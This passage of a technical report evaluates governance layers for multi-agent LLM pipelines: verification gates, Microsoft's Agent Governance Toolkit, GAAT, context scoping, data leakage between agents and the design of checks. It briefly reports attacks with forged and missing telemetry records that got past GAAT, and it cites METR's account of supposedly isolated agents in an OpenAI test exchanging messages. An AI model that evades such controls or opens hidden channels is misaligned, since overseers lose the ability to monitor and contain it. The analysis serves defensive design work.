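That lower figure isn't a reliability rate either. The eight blocks may have been correct or false alarms, and the log gives the same generic reason for all of them, so it can't be used to tell which. Coverage is also uncertain. Of 69 production tasks, 11 had any verification event, but some of the others may never have reached the point of claiming completion. All four production tasks that the system recorded as complete had gone through verification. Nguyen and Tran did not run the system without the gate, so the data cannot show whether the gate reduced errors.

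In another test, an automated adviser predicted whether claims were safe to accept but had no power to stop them. It flagged 518 of 2,044 samples as blocked or risky, and the records confirmed 2 of them, a precision of 0.39%. If the adviser had controlled the gate, it would have held up about a quarter of all claims.

The other 516 flagged samples may not all be false alarms. Only 1,548 of the 2,044 samples had a final outcome suitable for comparison, and the totals do not show how many of the remaining 496 were flagged. But the evidence in the adviser's favour is also weak, because although none of the 1,526 samples it marked as safe was a false success, the data contained only two confirmed blocked cases that it could have missed. Nguyen and Tran kept the adviser's role advisory, which seems right given these numbers.

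### Microsoft's toolkit: rules for actions

The Agent Governance Toolkit is the broadest of the four as software. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026) presents seven packages that developers can install separately. The central one is the policy engine, which checks permissions. The others add cryptographic identities for agents, privilege levels, a kill switch, reliability controls, compliance reports, controls on plugins and rules for training.

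The toolkit attaches to the middleware in Microsoft's Agent Framework, LangChain's callbacks and CrewAI's task decorators, so developers do not have to rewrite their agents. They can write rules in YAML, a plain configuration format, or in Rego or Cedar, two languages made for authorisation policies.

Some of the toolkit's features apply to groups of agents, not just single calls. In an example from Siddique, three agents make 40, 35 and 30 calls to an outside service within a minute. Each may be within its own limit, but the total of 105 exceeds a shared limit of 100, so the toolkit slows them down. With another feature, an agent declares its planned actions in advance, and the toolkit compares what the agent does with the plan. The developer chooses how the toolkit responds when an agent departs from its plan. One option, "soft-block", is poorly named because the action still goes ahead,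 and the toolkit only lowers the agent's trust score and raises an alert.

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* confirms that the toolkit checks whether an agent's actions are permitted. It does not govern "what agents think or say", or detect a hallucination in the text passed to a permitted tool. Developers can block text patterns, which helps with things like identity numbers, but pattern matching cannot determine whether $71.2 billion or $63.1 billion is the correct figure.

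The toolkit also does not automatically connect separate actions. If the rules allow an agent to read a customer database and to post to Slack, the agent can post the customer list in a public channel. The audit log records that an agent attempted an action and whether the rules allowed it, but not whether the action achieved anything or which documents influenced it.

This affects how to read the launch claim that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on a list from OWASP, a software security organisation. One of the ten is cascading failures, which sounds like the subject of this report's previous section. Microsoft addresses this risk with circuit breakers, which cut off a component that keeps failing, and enforced targets for service reliability. These suit a tool that returns errors or stops responding. A plausible wrong figure does neither, so it doesn't trigger a circuit breaker.

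Microsoft has since published an extension, the Agent Control Specification, that could partly close the gap. It defines eight interception points: when the agent starts and shuts down, when input arrives, before and after each model call, before and after each tool call, and before the agent returns its final output. At each point, the software can collect evidence from classifiers, LLM judges or other services, and a rule then allows, warns, denies or escalates. The next version of the toolkit adopts this specification.

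With the specification, a developer could add a service that looks up cost of goods sold after the researcher's model call, and a rule that denies the output if its figure differs from the one looked up. The specification provides a place for this check and a standard way to act on the result, but the developer still has to build the lookup.

The speed claims also need to be matched to what Microsoft measured. The launch post says that the policy engine takes under 0.1 milliseconds at the 99th percentile, meaning that 99% of decisions are faster than that. Microsoft's *Governance Overhead Benchmark* (2026) gives these times for one action:

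| Configuration | Median | 99th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| No governance | 0.0005 ms | 0.0007 ms |
| Policy check only | 0.0086 ms | 0.0321 ms |
| Policy, trust and privilege checks, plus audit log | 0.0690 ms | 0.4160 ms |

The claim holds for the policy check alone. With the full set of checks and the log, the 99th percentile latency is four times the advertised limit. At the median, about two thirds of the added time is spent writing the tamper-evident log. Microsoft ran the benchmark inside one program, with no network or file access. For agents on different machines, Microsoft expects 5 to 50 milliseconds per interaction, mostly for cryptographic checks and network travel, according to its limitations document.

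Three handoffs would then add 15 to 150 milliseconds, which is still small compared with model calls, which take 200 to 2,000 milliseconds each according to the benchmark. A truth check that asks a second model to read the filing would take about as long as any other model call.

Microsoft reports more than 9,500 software tests across the packages. These check whether the code behaves as designed, not whether pipelines that use it produce better results. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists releases up to version 4.1.0 that are still public previews and cites no production deployments.

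### GAAT: rules that follow data across agents

Pathak and Jain use telemetry, the stream of records a running program sends out about its own activity, to trigger enforcement while the agents are still working. Operators usually display these records on dashboards and look into problems afterwards.

GAAT has five layers. Agents work in the first. In the second, added code labels each operation with the type and sensitivity of the data, the legal jurisdiction and the chain of agents the data has passed through, then signs the record cryptographically. The third layer collects the records and checks for forged, repeated or missing ones. The fourth checks the records against 25 rules, and the fifth enforces the result.

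Enforcement has five levels: allow, alert, flag, redirect and quarantine. The level depends on the violation and on the agent's recent history:

level = min(4, base + ⌊H/k⌋)

Base is the starting level for that violation, H is the number of the agent's recent violations, and k is the number of violations that raise the level by one. The brackets mean rounding down. If k is 2 and the starting level is 1 (alert), four recent violations raise the level by two, to 3 (redirect). At level 4, GAAT cuts the agent off from its messages, tools and network. A burst of violations leads straight to quarantine, which only a human operator can lift.

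The chain of agents attached to each record lets GAAT catch violations that no single handoff reveals. In one case, an order agent sends a European customer's personal data to a shipping agent, which is allowed. The shipping agent then forwards it to an analytics agent hosted in the United States. Checking that second handoff alone would reveal nothing unusual, because the message doesn't show where the data came from. GAAT has the whole path, so it can apply a rule that the data must stay in the EU. Its gate uses provenance to decide, whereas in DCGRA the address comes only after the gate has decided.

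To test GAAT, Pathak and Jain ran five agents that processed shop orders containing personal data. They planted 25 violations in each of ten 500-operation runs. The violations were of four types: missing consent, bias above a threshold, data in the wrong jurisdiction, and unauthorised access. They compared GAAT with a dashboard, Amazon's Cedar policy language, a central gateway, and checks at each agent's boundary in the style of NVIDIA's NeMo Guardrails. The number of escapes below is calculated from their percentages and the total of 250 violations.

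| System | Violations prevented | Escapes out of 250 | Legitimate operations wrongly stopped or flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dashboard only | 27.1% | about 182 | 0.0% |
| Cedar | 76.8% | about 58 | 2.5% |
| Checks at each agent | 78.8% | about 53 | 4.2% |
| Central gateway | 89.4% | about 27 | 1.8% |
| GAAT | 98.3% | about 4 | 0.9% |

The comparison favours GAAT in two ways. The other systems ran without its labels and data paths, and Pathak and Jain used those systems' default settings without asking their makers how to tune them. Pathak and Jain reply that the difference is structural, because a check at one boundary cannot detect a violation spread over several, however it is tuned. That is true of the data-residency case, but a missing consent or an unauthorised access may well be detectable at a single boundary, and the published totals are not broken down by the four types of violation.

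Tests with parts of GAAT removed are more informative about why it works. Without the added context in the records, 12.4% of violations escaped. When Pathak and Jain replaced the five levels with just allow and deny, wrongly stopped or flagged operations rose from 1.1% to 8.9%, because the system had no intermediate option for borderline cases.

The timing is harder to interpret. Pathak and Jain count a violation as prevented only if GAAT blocked it before the operation completed. But they measure enforcement time from the end of the recorded operation, with a median of 127 milliseconds, so that operation is normally over before GAAT acts. The two definitions are consistent only if GAAT stops a later step, such as the analytics agent's use of the data after it has arrived.

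Pathak and Jain also report 99.7% prevention on 12,000 traces recorded over 48 hours, and say that the remaining 0.3% amounted to about 37 violations. Since 37 is about 0.3% of 12,000, they appear to have divided by all traces, including those where nothing was wrong, so the figure is probably not a prevention rate. If 600 of the traces (5%) had contained a violation, 37 escapes would mean a prevention rate of about 94%. They call 99.7% the production-representative figure, but the planted-violation result is better founded.

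Neither figure concerns factual errors, because GAAT's labels describe what kind of data a message contains and where it may go, not whether the message is correct.

### What happens when the layer itself fails

None of the four designs lets the agent that did the work decide whether to proceed. They attach scores, packets or labels to the work so that code has something definite to evaluate, and they all provide for human review at some point. None of their published tests measures whether the pipeline's final output contains fewer false statements.

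These layers also introduce a weakness by making every agent depend on shared components. Pathak and Jain criticise the central gateway in their comparison as a single point of failure, because every request must pass through it. GAAT spreads its work over several servers, which protects against the loss of one machine, but its agents still depend on the same rules, data classifier and authority for issuing cryptographic keys. If the classifier marks European personal data as harmless, all 25 rules work from the wrong label. If someone steals an agent's key, GAAT will accept forged records as genuine.

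A layer can also stop agents that have done nothing wrong. Pathak and Jain estimate this risk from ε, the share of records that noise corrupts, and δ, the rate of false alarms on the rest:

P(false quarantine) ≤ ε + (1 − ε)·δ

With ε = 0.02 and δ = 0.011, the limit is about 3.1%. The formula assumes that noise affects records independently, but faults often came in clusters, so the limit held in only 84% of the simulations. In a one-way pipeline, quarantining any one agent stops the whole run, so the Boeing report would not reach the reader if GAAT wrongly isolated the analyst.

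Failing closed can stop more attacks than failing open, but it reduces availability. When Pathak and Jain attacked GAAT with forged records, 18.4% of the attacks got past it in fail-open mode and 1.3% in fail-closed mode, and failing closed reduced availability by 8.2%. They use fail-closed mode only for high-risk operations, which make up 18% of the total. When records were missing, 7.7% of attacks got through in both modes, and failing closed reduced availability by 11.5%. GAAT did not detect the missing records in those attacks, so no setting for handling detected gaps could have stopped them.

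The simplest failure is installing a layer without configuring it. Microsoft's toolkit denies an action if an error occurs while it is evaluating a rule, but if the developer has forgotten to load any rules, it allows everything by default. Microsoft warns in its limitations document that the dashboard can still show the agent as "governed" in this state, and recommends a strict mode for production that denies every action no rule explicitly allows.

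## How can a layer limit what each agent sees, and what does that cost?

A governance layer can limit an agent's context loosely, by shortening the text, or strictly, by removing the agent's access to a source or tool. Developers usually limit context to make runs cheaper, improve accuracy or leak less private data, and the evidence differs for each goal. The drawback is that an agent cannot use information it never receives.

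### Methods, from loosest to strictest

The loosest method shortens the conversation history. A filter drops messages, and a summariser, usually another language model, rewrites messages in fewer words. *Less Context, Better Agents* (2026) describes both for an agent that itemises expense reports. One version keeps only the five most recent tool calls and their results, and another adds an automatic summary of the earlier conversation. A filter like this selects by age, so if the Boeing researcher opened the filing and then made five more calls, the filter would drop the page showing $63.1 billion. A summary might preserve the figure, but only if the summarising model identifies it as important. In *Don't Build Multi-Agents*, Yan (2025) says this kind of compression is hard to get right. Yan's company, Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has fine-tuned a smaller model to do it.

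Role-based routing sends each agent only the messages its role requires. Using several agents doesn't limit what each one sees by itself. *MarkovSim* (2026), a review of agent systems for computer simulation, notes that in a group chat a manager broadcasts every message to every agent. The agents divide the labour, but each has the same growing conversation in its context. Other systems split the work into stages and give each agent its own context. One, for quantum chemistry, has more than twenty agents in up to six levels, and the lower levels pass short results upward. Its developers later added a shared file that the agents write to, because the handoffs were losing information.

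Under a stricter rule, each agent declares in advance which fields it will read, and the software supplies only those. The Boeing analyst might declare this year's cost and last year's, and would then get two numbers without the surrounding text.

Software can also pass on the data itself instead of a description of it. *CaveAgent* (Ran, Wan and colleagues, 2026) keeps data in a running Python program. The model writes code that refers to a table by name, and the program can pass the table itself to the next user, so no model has to copy it out as text. The Boeing analyst could write code that divides one cell by another, which removes the risk of miscopying a digit, but one of those cells would still contain the researcher's $71.2 billion.

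In tests with single agents, CaveAgent used 28.4% fewer tokens (the words and word fragments that models process) than the best alternative, and it improved results in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark. For multi-agent systems, Ran and colleagues report only case studies. In one, agents in a simulated town share a single program, so when one agent changes the weather, the others see the change immediately. This is a typed handoff with very little scoping. If every agent can alter a shared table, a wrong figure can reach the others without any message for a gate to check.

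The strictest method is to remove a source or tool entirely, as DCGRA does with its list of permitted sources. Read-only helpers are a common example of removing tools. Yan notes that in June 2025 the helper agents in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, usually answered questions and did not write code. An agent that never receives a tool's description is unlikely to request it, but a model can output any tool name, so the layer still has to refuse such requests.

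### IBM's structured state management

Asthana, DeLuca and Patel (2026), in *Structured State Management for Agentic Data Pipelines*, a workshop paper from IBM Research, build a pipeline on declared fields. Every stage's output goes into a store under its own key. If Dₛ is the set of keys that stage s has declared, its context is

context(s) = ⋃ Store[k], for every k in Dₛ

which means the records under those keys and nothing else from the store. Each stage then runs as follows:

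1. The engine collects the declared records.
2. It calls the model with them.
3. It checks the output against a schema, which lists the required fields and their types.
4. If the output passes, the engine saves it for later stages.
5. If the output fails, the engine repeats the call with the same records and adds the error message.

When all retries fail, the engine stops with an error report. A person can then correct the output, which is a small structured record, and resume the run from that point.

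The main test was to find the cause of a fault in Kubernetes, which runs software across many machines. The first stage reads the logs and writes a short record, and the second classifies the anomalies in it. The third stage works out the cause from both records, reading the first stage's output directly rather than through the second. The Boeing reviewer could likewise declare the page of the filing as an input, even though two other agents work between it and the researcher.

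Asthana and colleagues compared this design with a single prompt that contains the whole task and with the same five stages in a fixed sequence. They ran each design ten times on GPT-4 and measured recovery by removing one required field from the third stage's output.

| | Single prompt | Fixed sequence | Structured state management |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model calls | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Tokens in a normal run | 904 | 2,553 | 2,716 |
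| Seconds in a normal run | 10.4 | 22.8 | 28.8 |
| Tokens to recover from the failure | 904 | 1,632 | 436 |
| Correct answers | 100% | 100% | 100% |

All three designs were correct in every run, so the study shows more efficient recovery, not fewer errors. A schema check also always catches a missing field, but it would have accepted "71.2".

Whether structured state management saves tokens overall depends on how often something fails. A normal run uses 1,812 more tokens than the single prompt, and each recovery uses 468 fewer, so a run would need about four failures to make up the difference. Without injected errors, 2 of 100 stage executions failed in this test, or about one failure in every ten five-stage runs. Structured state management compares better with the fixed sequence. Normal runs use about the same number of tokens, given how much the counts varied, and each recovery uses 1,196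 fewer.

That second saving seems to come from checking each stage's output rather than from giving each stage less to read. The fixed sequence has the same stages and uses a similar number of tokens in normal runs. It uses more after a failure because it reruns stages three to five, while IBM's engine catches the missing field before stage four begins and repeats only stage three. A pipeline that gave each stage more context but kept the same check after each one might save nearly as much.

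The test also provides little evidence about long inputs. Asthana and colleagues describe the input as 84,000 records, but a prompt of 904 tokens cannot hold that many, so the model must have received an extract or a summary. A single prompt would have to repeat a long input in full on every retry, so the staged design could save far more there. A second task, debugging two files of code, gave the same pattern on a similarly small scale. Recovery used 703, 933 and 460 tokens, and normal runs of the staged designs again used about three times as many tokens as the single prompt.

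Scoping can also reduce the number of tokens read in normal runs, compared with a single agent that rereads its whole history at every step. If each of 40 steps adds 500 tokens, the single agent reads 500 tokens at the first step, 1,000 at the second and so on, for a total of 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 40) = 410,000 tokens. If five agents take eight steps each and start with an empty context, they read 5 × 500 × (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 90,000 tokens, or 78% less. The real saving would be smaller because the agents have to pass results to one another. Wei (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs*, cites a reduction of up to 82% for another group's system that gives each sub-goal its own context. Wei's paper is a design proposal without experiments. It also proposes keeping the record of failed attempts in a separate context, so that faulty reasoning from one attempt does not mislead later steps.

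### Does more text make an agent less accurate?

Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, tested whether models do worse on long inputs even when they can find everything they need. Each long input had the facts of a problem at the start, filler text in the middle and the question at the end. In a separate test, the model had to recite the facts and the question word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, but its accuracy in answering them was 24.2% lower than on the short versions.

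Results varied widely among commercial models. With 30,000 tokens of blank space as filler, GPT-4o lost 1.0 point on the multiple-choice questions and Claude 3.5 lost 67.6, while Gemini gained 6.2 points on school mathematics. Claude's scores on two tasks are identical at all four lengths, so one set is probably a copying error.

Liu (2026), in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, argues that length is mostly not the cause of errors in retrieval, where the model only has to find a fact. Liu hid a sentence such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text and asked for the code. When the surrounding text was neutral, a 1.5-billion-parameter model was right at least 96% of the time, even at 32,000 tokens. When Liu filled the same space with sentences that gave codes for various nouns, sometimes including the river, accuracy fell to between 11% and 21%.

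Nearly all of this loss came from sentences that gave the river a second code. In texts of up to 2,048 tokens where all the other sentences were about different nouns, accuracy stayed at 97% or higher. The text didn't mark which of the river's two codes was right, so even a perfect reader would have had to guess, and part of the loss reflects that ambiguity rather than a weakness of the model. For a pipeline, the result supports resolving contradictions before a handoff more than it supports cutting text. An agent that receives both $71.2 billion and $63.1 billion for the same item and year needs to know where each figure came from. Last year's cost is more like a code for a different noun, so it should cause less confusion, although a real filing is much harder to read than Liu's sentences.

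Du and colleagues' strongest evidence for an effect of length alone was that accuracy still fell when they hid the filler from the model but kept the question just as far from the facts. When Liu repeated this in the code task at 32,000 tokens, hiding the filler lowered accuracy by 46 points and leaving it visible did not lower it at all, which suggests that the drop comes from hiding the filler. Length may still matter for reasoning. On multiple-choice questions, 4,096 tokens of blank space lowered a small model's accuracy from 59.1% to 36.0%, though the same amount of neutral text lowered it only to 57.5%. Liu's retrieval results come from one artificial task and models of at most 3 billion parameters.

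Larger and newer models handle long inputs better, but their performance still declines as inputs grow. *ATLAS* (2026) tested 26 models on inputs of 8,000 to 1 million tokens. Most got steadily worse up to 128,000 tokens, and some then dropped sharply. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 12.0 points between 128,000 and 256,000 tokens, and GLM-4.7 fell from 30.1 to 7.0. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 did not drop this sharply. *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026) varied task difficulty on inputs of 128,000 tokens and more. Several frontier models did well on the easier versions of the tasks, but all models' performance collapsed as the tasks became harder.

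The Boeing researcher's table is far shorter than any of these inputs, so there is little reason to trim it for accuracy. The evidence matters more for agents that work for hours and accumulate failed attempts. *MarkovSim* cites an engineering agent that lost track of its constraints as trial and error filled its context, and could then change the simulated model's parameters arbitrarily.

### Private data in messages between agents

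Scoping can also keep private data from agents that don't need it. *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026) tested this with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario has 29 sensitive fields, and the task requires three of them. For example, an agent that schedules appointments needs the patient's name and preferences but not the diagnosis. A run counts as a leak on a channel if any unneeded field appears there.

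In 4,979 runs with two agents, private data leaked into the final output in 27.2% of cases and into the messages between agents in 68.8%. A single agent doing the same work leaked private data in 43.2% of its final outputs. Adding a second agent therefore reduced leaks in the final output, but it also created a channel that leaked more often than the single agent had. In 41.7% of runs, private data appeared in the messages or the shared memory but not in the final output, so an auditor who read only the final output would have missed it.

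Under the strict definition used for these figures, a leak between agents occurs when one tells the other even a single field that the task does not require, whether or not anyone outside the system sees it. Leak rates varied widely among the models tested, which were GPT-4o and others of its generation. Claude 3.5 Sonnet leaked in messages between agents in 28.1% of runs, and Mistral Large in 96.2%.

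El Yagoubi and colleagues also tested four agent frameworks without attacks and found that messages between agents leaked in 28% to 35% of runs. They attribute the higher rate of 68.8% in their main experiment to its attacks. Their breakdown of that experiment contradicts this, because 69.3% of runs without attacks leaked, compared with 66.3% of runs with the strongest attacks. The framework tests used a smaller sample, but the reason for the gap is unclear.

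Common protections did little for internal messages. In scenarios chosen to test defences, an instruction to respect privacy reduced internal leaks from 31% to 29%. A filter on the final output cut leaks in that output from 48% to 1%, but it does not check internal messages, which still leaked at 31%. El Yagoubi and colleagues built an interceptor that masks unneeded fields in messages and shared memory. In 120 scenarios, it reduced internal leaks from 31.5% to 2.4%. Task completion fell from 78.6% to 73.9%, mostly because some agents legitimately needed to share the data.

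### When agents need more context

In a 2025 essay, Yan argued against narrow contexts. Suppose a main agent is building a copy of the game Flappy Bird and assigns the background to one helper and the bird to another. The first helper produces something that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second produces a bird that moves wrongly. Sending both helpers the original request may not be enough, because the main agent's earlier conversation and tool calls also affect what the request means. Even if they receive all of this context, helpers working in parallel cannot see each other's choices and may produce clashing styles. Yan therefore advised developers to share complete records of each agent's work and, in most cases, to use a single agent.

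The same problem can affect declared fields. If the Boeing researcher left one division's costs out of the total, an analyst who receives only two numbers cannot know that. The schema's designer has to anticipate such decisions and include a field for them.

Ten months later, Yan (2026), in *Multi-Agents*, reported that several agents can work well together if only one of them makes changes and the others advise it. At Cognition, a model that the main agent consults on a hard problem gets a full copy of the main agent's context, since a partial copy might omit something important. A code reviewer does best without any of the coding agent's history. It finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe. This is a company's account of its own product, and Yan gives no figures for a reviewer that sees the history.

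Cognition's reviewer starts without the history, but it reads the changed code and can look up anything else it needs in the project. The Boeing reviewer had neither the researcher's history nor the filing. Yan's experience supports keeping the researcher's reasoning from the reviewer, as long as the reviewer can open the filing.

Experiments that vary the context directly also show that too little can hurt performance. *AOrchestra* (2026) compared three ways to brief a helper agent on 50 tasks from GAIA, a benchmark for general AI assistants. Helpers that received only an instruction failed because they lacked earlier results and details. Helpers that inherited the full context also received irrelevant material. Helpers scored best when the main agent selected and compressed their context for the task. This approach requires a model to judge what is relevant each time, whereas declared keys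 fix the selection in advance.

*Decentralized Multi-Agent Systems with Shared Context* (2026) replaced two agents' shared record of findings with messages between them. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computing tasks, accuracy with GPT-6 Astra fell by 3.0 percentage points, and the pair's speed fell from 1.54 to 1.09 times that of a single agent. The paper's explanation is that messages do not build up into a record that agents can revisit and correct, so agents miss findings and fixes more easily.

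The effect also depends on the task. In *When Context Hurts* (2026), teams of five Claude Sonnet 4 agents worked on ten design tasks. Passing on context improved results on convergent tasks, which lead towards one solution, but worsened them on others. A report with one correct cost figure is probably closer to a convergent task. If so, the Boeing pipeline should by default share the evidence and remove only what a particular agent has no use for.

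### Channels outside the layer's control

A layer can limit only what passes through it. If it withholds the filing from the reviewer but the reviewer has a web search tool, the reviewer can find the filing online. That might improve the report, but the declared keys would no longer describe everything the reviewer had read.

The same gap affects private data. In a smaller test, El Yagoubi and colleagues found that agents sent unneeded sensitive data to outside tools in 62% to 86% of scenarios, depending on the model, and that leaks into system logs were even more frequent. Their interceptor covers only messages and shared memory, so it would not have stopped either kind of leak. A governance layer that saves the full text of every handoff as provenance can add to the problem, because its log holds another copy of the data.

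Agents may also get information through routes that nobody planned. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that agents in an OpenAI test had exchanged messages even though they were supposed to be isolated. Closing such routes requires limits on the program that runs the agent, such as file permissions, separate accounts and restricted network access, because choosing what goes into each prompt does not close them. These limits apply whatever text the agent has received.

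## How does a gate decide whether an output may move on?

A gate can detect an error only if it conflicts with something the gate can access, such as a format, a rule, a document or another model's training. The table shows what six common checks do when the Boeing researcher hands over "$71.2B" and the filing gives the figure as $63.1 billion.

| Check | What it compares the output with | Result for "$71.2B" |
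|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Required fields and types | Passes, because it is a number in the right field |
| Coded rule | Limits and arithmetic the developer wrote | Usually passes |
| Source comparison | The filing | Fails |
| Entailment model | A passage from the filing | Should fail, given the right passage |
| LLM judge | Its instructions, its training and any documents supplied | Without the filing, may well pass |
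| Agreement among models | The models' answers or verdicts | Fails only if enough of the models disagree with the figure |

### What each check can and cannot detect

Schema validation catches missing fields, text where a number should be, and output that the next program cannot parse. In *VReAct*, a design for checking agents' work at several levels, Afoud and Wu (2026) point out that coded checks give the same answer every time but miss any error the code does not test for.

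Coded rules can also test whether figures are consistent. A rule that recomputes the analyst's percentage from $71.2 billion and last year's cost gets 8.3% again, so the error passes. A rule that compares separate lines of the accounts can catch it. Sales minus cost of goods sold should equal gross profit, and if the researcher copied sales and gross profit correctly, the two sides differ by $8.1 billion. This shows that one of the three figures is wrong, but not which one. If an agent calculated the gross profit from the wrong cost, the figures agree and the rule misses the error.

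Comparing the output with its source catches the wrong cost directly, but the comparison has to allow for rounding and units. Singh and Pawar's gates allow a 2% difference, so rounding $71.2 billion to $71 billion does not raise an alarm. A gate also has to recognise that 71,200 in a table of millions means $71.2 billion. Of 266 interventions by these gates, only one rejected a correct value. Singh and Pawar call this a false positive rate of 0.4%, but it is the share of interventions that were wrong, not the share of correct figures that the gates stopped. The test conditions were also probably favourable, because FinanceBench comes with expert answers and supporting passages, whereas a gate in a working pipeline first has to find the right line in the filing.

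A looser version only checks whether the value appears somewhere in the source, so last year's cost would pass. Afoud and Wu give the example of a four-step question that asks for the son of the navigator who explored, for England, the east coast of the continent where Ignacio Esparza was born. The agent correctly placed the birth in Mexico, then named the wrong navigator, and from him arrived at James Cook. Each answer was of the expected type and appeared in a retrieved passage, so it passed every check. But one step produced a person where the next expected a region, and code that compared those two types would have caught the mismatch.

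An entailment model takes a passage and a claim, and labels the passage as supporting the claim, contradicting it or leaving it open. Given the right line of the filing, it should label the $71.2 billion claim a contradiction. It could also catch the writer's claim that supply chain disruptions raised costs, which number matching cannot. If the passage gives no reason for the change, the model should label the claim "open", and the gate has to treat that label as a failure.

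In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested how well general-purpose language models do this labelling. On 1,000 items, nine models disagreed with the majority of 100 human annotators 28% to 36% of the time. Kohli chose many items on which people disagree, so the error rate should be lower for a plain conflict between two numbers. The result doesn't show how well smaller models trained specifically for entailment would do.

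An LLM judge can assess things that are hard to express in code, such as whether an explanation follows from the evidence. It can also help developers find missing rules. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a judge caught an agent submitting an unfilled placeholder as its answer, which all seven coded answer checks had passed. Three lines of code were enough to catch this error in future. Afoud and Wu recommend running a judge during development, writing coded checks for the errors it repeatedly finds, and then using it in operation only for questions of meaning.

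### How many stops are justified?

Suppose 1,000 artifacts reach a gate and 100 are faulty. The gate catches 75% of the faulty ones and wrongly stops 5% of the good ones.

| | Stopped | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 faulty artifacts | 75 | 25 |
| 900 good artifacts | 45 | 855 |

The gate stops 120 artifacts, and 75 of those stops (62.5%) are justified. Of the 880 artifacts that pass, 25 (2.8%) are faulty, compared with 10% before the gate.

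When faults are rare, a much smaller share of the same gate's stops are justified. If only 10 of the 1,000 artifacts were faulty, the gate would stop 7 or 8 of them and about 50 good ones, so only 13% of its stops would be justified.

False alarms also add up along a pipeline. If three gates each have a 5% chance of flagging a correct artifact, and their errors are independent, a run with no faults passes all three with probability 0.95³ ≈ 0.86, so the gates interrupt about 14% of clean runs. The effect is larger if the 5% applies to each figure instead of each artifact, because a table of twenty correct figures then has a 64% chance of raising at least one false alarm.

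Accuracy is a poor way to compare gates. The gate in the example gives the right verdict on 930 of 1,000 artifacts, or 93%. A gate that passes everything scores 90% and does nothing. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, a study of models that check other models' answers, use a measure called verifier gain instead:

gain = share of accepted answers that are correct − share of all answers that are correct

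In the example, the gain is 97.2% − 90% = 7.2 percentage points, and it is zero for the gate that passes everything. The measure estimates how much accuracy would improve if the agent kept producing new answers until the gate accepted one. In Lu and colleagues' tests, it predicted the actual improvement well when agents had up to ten attempts.

### What happens after the verdict?

Besides passing, returning or blocking an artifact, a gate can pass it with a tag such as "not checked against the filing" or escalate it to a person. A tag suits cases where the gate found no matching line, but it only helps if later agents keep it. A writer agent that changes "$71.2B, unconfirmed" to "significant cost headwinds" removes the warning.

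When a gate returns an artifact for revision, a specific objection works best. "The cited page gives $63.1 billion" identifies what to correct, whereas "this figure looks high" may only lead the researcher to produce a different plausible number.

Revision can also damage good work. *Vestrum*, by Parashar, Douglass and colleagues (2026), describes a system that automatically tries changes to the software around an agent and keeps those that help. During development, the system tried auditors that re-examined every finished answer. On one benchmark they fixed 5 wrong answers and made 9 correct ones wrong, and on another they fixed 2 and made 6 wrong. On its memory benchmarks, the system instead kept checks that compare an intermediate result with recorded evidence. The numbers of changed answers are small, but they are a reason to measure what happens to good artifacts that a gate sends back.

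Retries need a limit partly because each one gives a faulty artifact another chance to pass. Suppose an agent keeps producing faulty versions and a judge catches each one with probability 0.75, independently. The chance that one gets through within three attempts is 1 − 0.75³ ≈ 58%, compared with 25% for a single attempt. Code that compares the figure with the filing avoids this problem because it rejects "$71.2B" every time.

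A gate can also raise objections that are impossible to satisfy. In Afoud and Wu's pilot, a judge rejected all five plans it checked because they did not guarantee that a search would return the right entity. No plan can guarantee that, so retrying could not help, and the system fell back on answering the questions without a plan.

The choice between failing open and failing closed also arises when the retries run out. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, implements both for customer-service agents. One version lets the action proceed after two failed corrections, and another stops and hands the case to a person. Afoud and Wu's design always fails closed. It returns either an accepted answer or a refusal that identifies the level where the work failed, so the receiving program can distinguish an answer from a refusal.

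When a check is unavailable, the consequences of failing open or closed depend on how many artifacts are faulty. If the lookup service is down for 10 of the 1,000 artifacts in the example, about one of those ten is faulty. Failing open lets that one through unchecked, while failing closed delays about nine good ones. The delay is probably worth it for a report that goes straight to investors, but a tag may be enough for a draft that a person will compare with the filing anyway.

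Reviewers' time limits how many artifacts a gate can escalate. If all 120 stopped artifacts out of 1,000 go to a reviewer who needs five minutes for each, the review takes ten hours, and 45 of the 120 turn out to be fine.

### VeriMAP: a planner that writes the checks

Someone has to write the checks, and a developer cannot foresee every subtask an agent system will create. Xu, Mitra and colleagues (2025), in *Verification-Aware Planning for Multi-Agent Systems*, give this job to the model that plans the work. Their system, VeriMAP, runs as follows:

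1. The planner splits the task into subtasks, names each subtask's inputs and outputs, and writes checks for each one. Some checks are Python code and others are plain-language criteria for an LLM judge.
2. A cheaper model carries out a subtask. It sees the instructions and inputs for that subtask but not the overall task.
3. A verifier runs all the checks, and the output must pass every one.
4. If any check fails, the cheaper model tries again with the error message or the judge's explanation, up to three attempts in total.
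5. If those attempts fail, the planner writes a new plan and the work starts again. After five plans, the system reports failure.

For the Boeing researcher, the planner could require a number in billions of dollars and add a check that looks up the cited line in the filing. The planner writes the checks before anyone has extracted the figure, so it can specify how to find the right value but not the value itself.

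On one algebra problem from the tests, a Python check written by VeriMAP's planner caught an error that a generic LLM check missed. The problem asks for a value of x that never solves a given equation, whatever the value of a second quantity, a. The agent proposed 2 and −2, but −2 solves the equation for every a. The generic check saw only the preceding step and accepted both values. VeriMAP also supplied the original equation, and the Python check rejected −2.

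Xu and colleagues tested VeriMAP on five benchmarks, with GPT-4.1 as planner and GPT-4o-mini carrying out the subtasks. They compared it with a single GPT-4.1 agent and with a similar pipeline whose only check was an LLM judge that compared each output with its instructions. The last two columns appear to be shares of all tasks.

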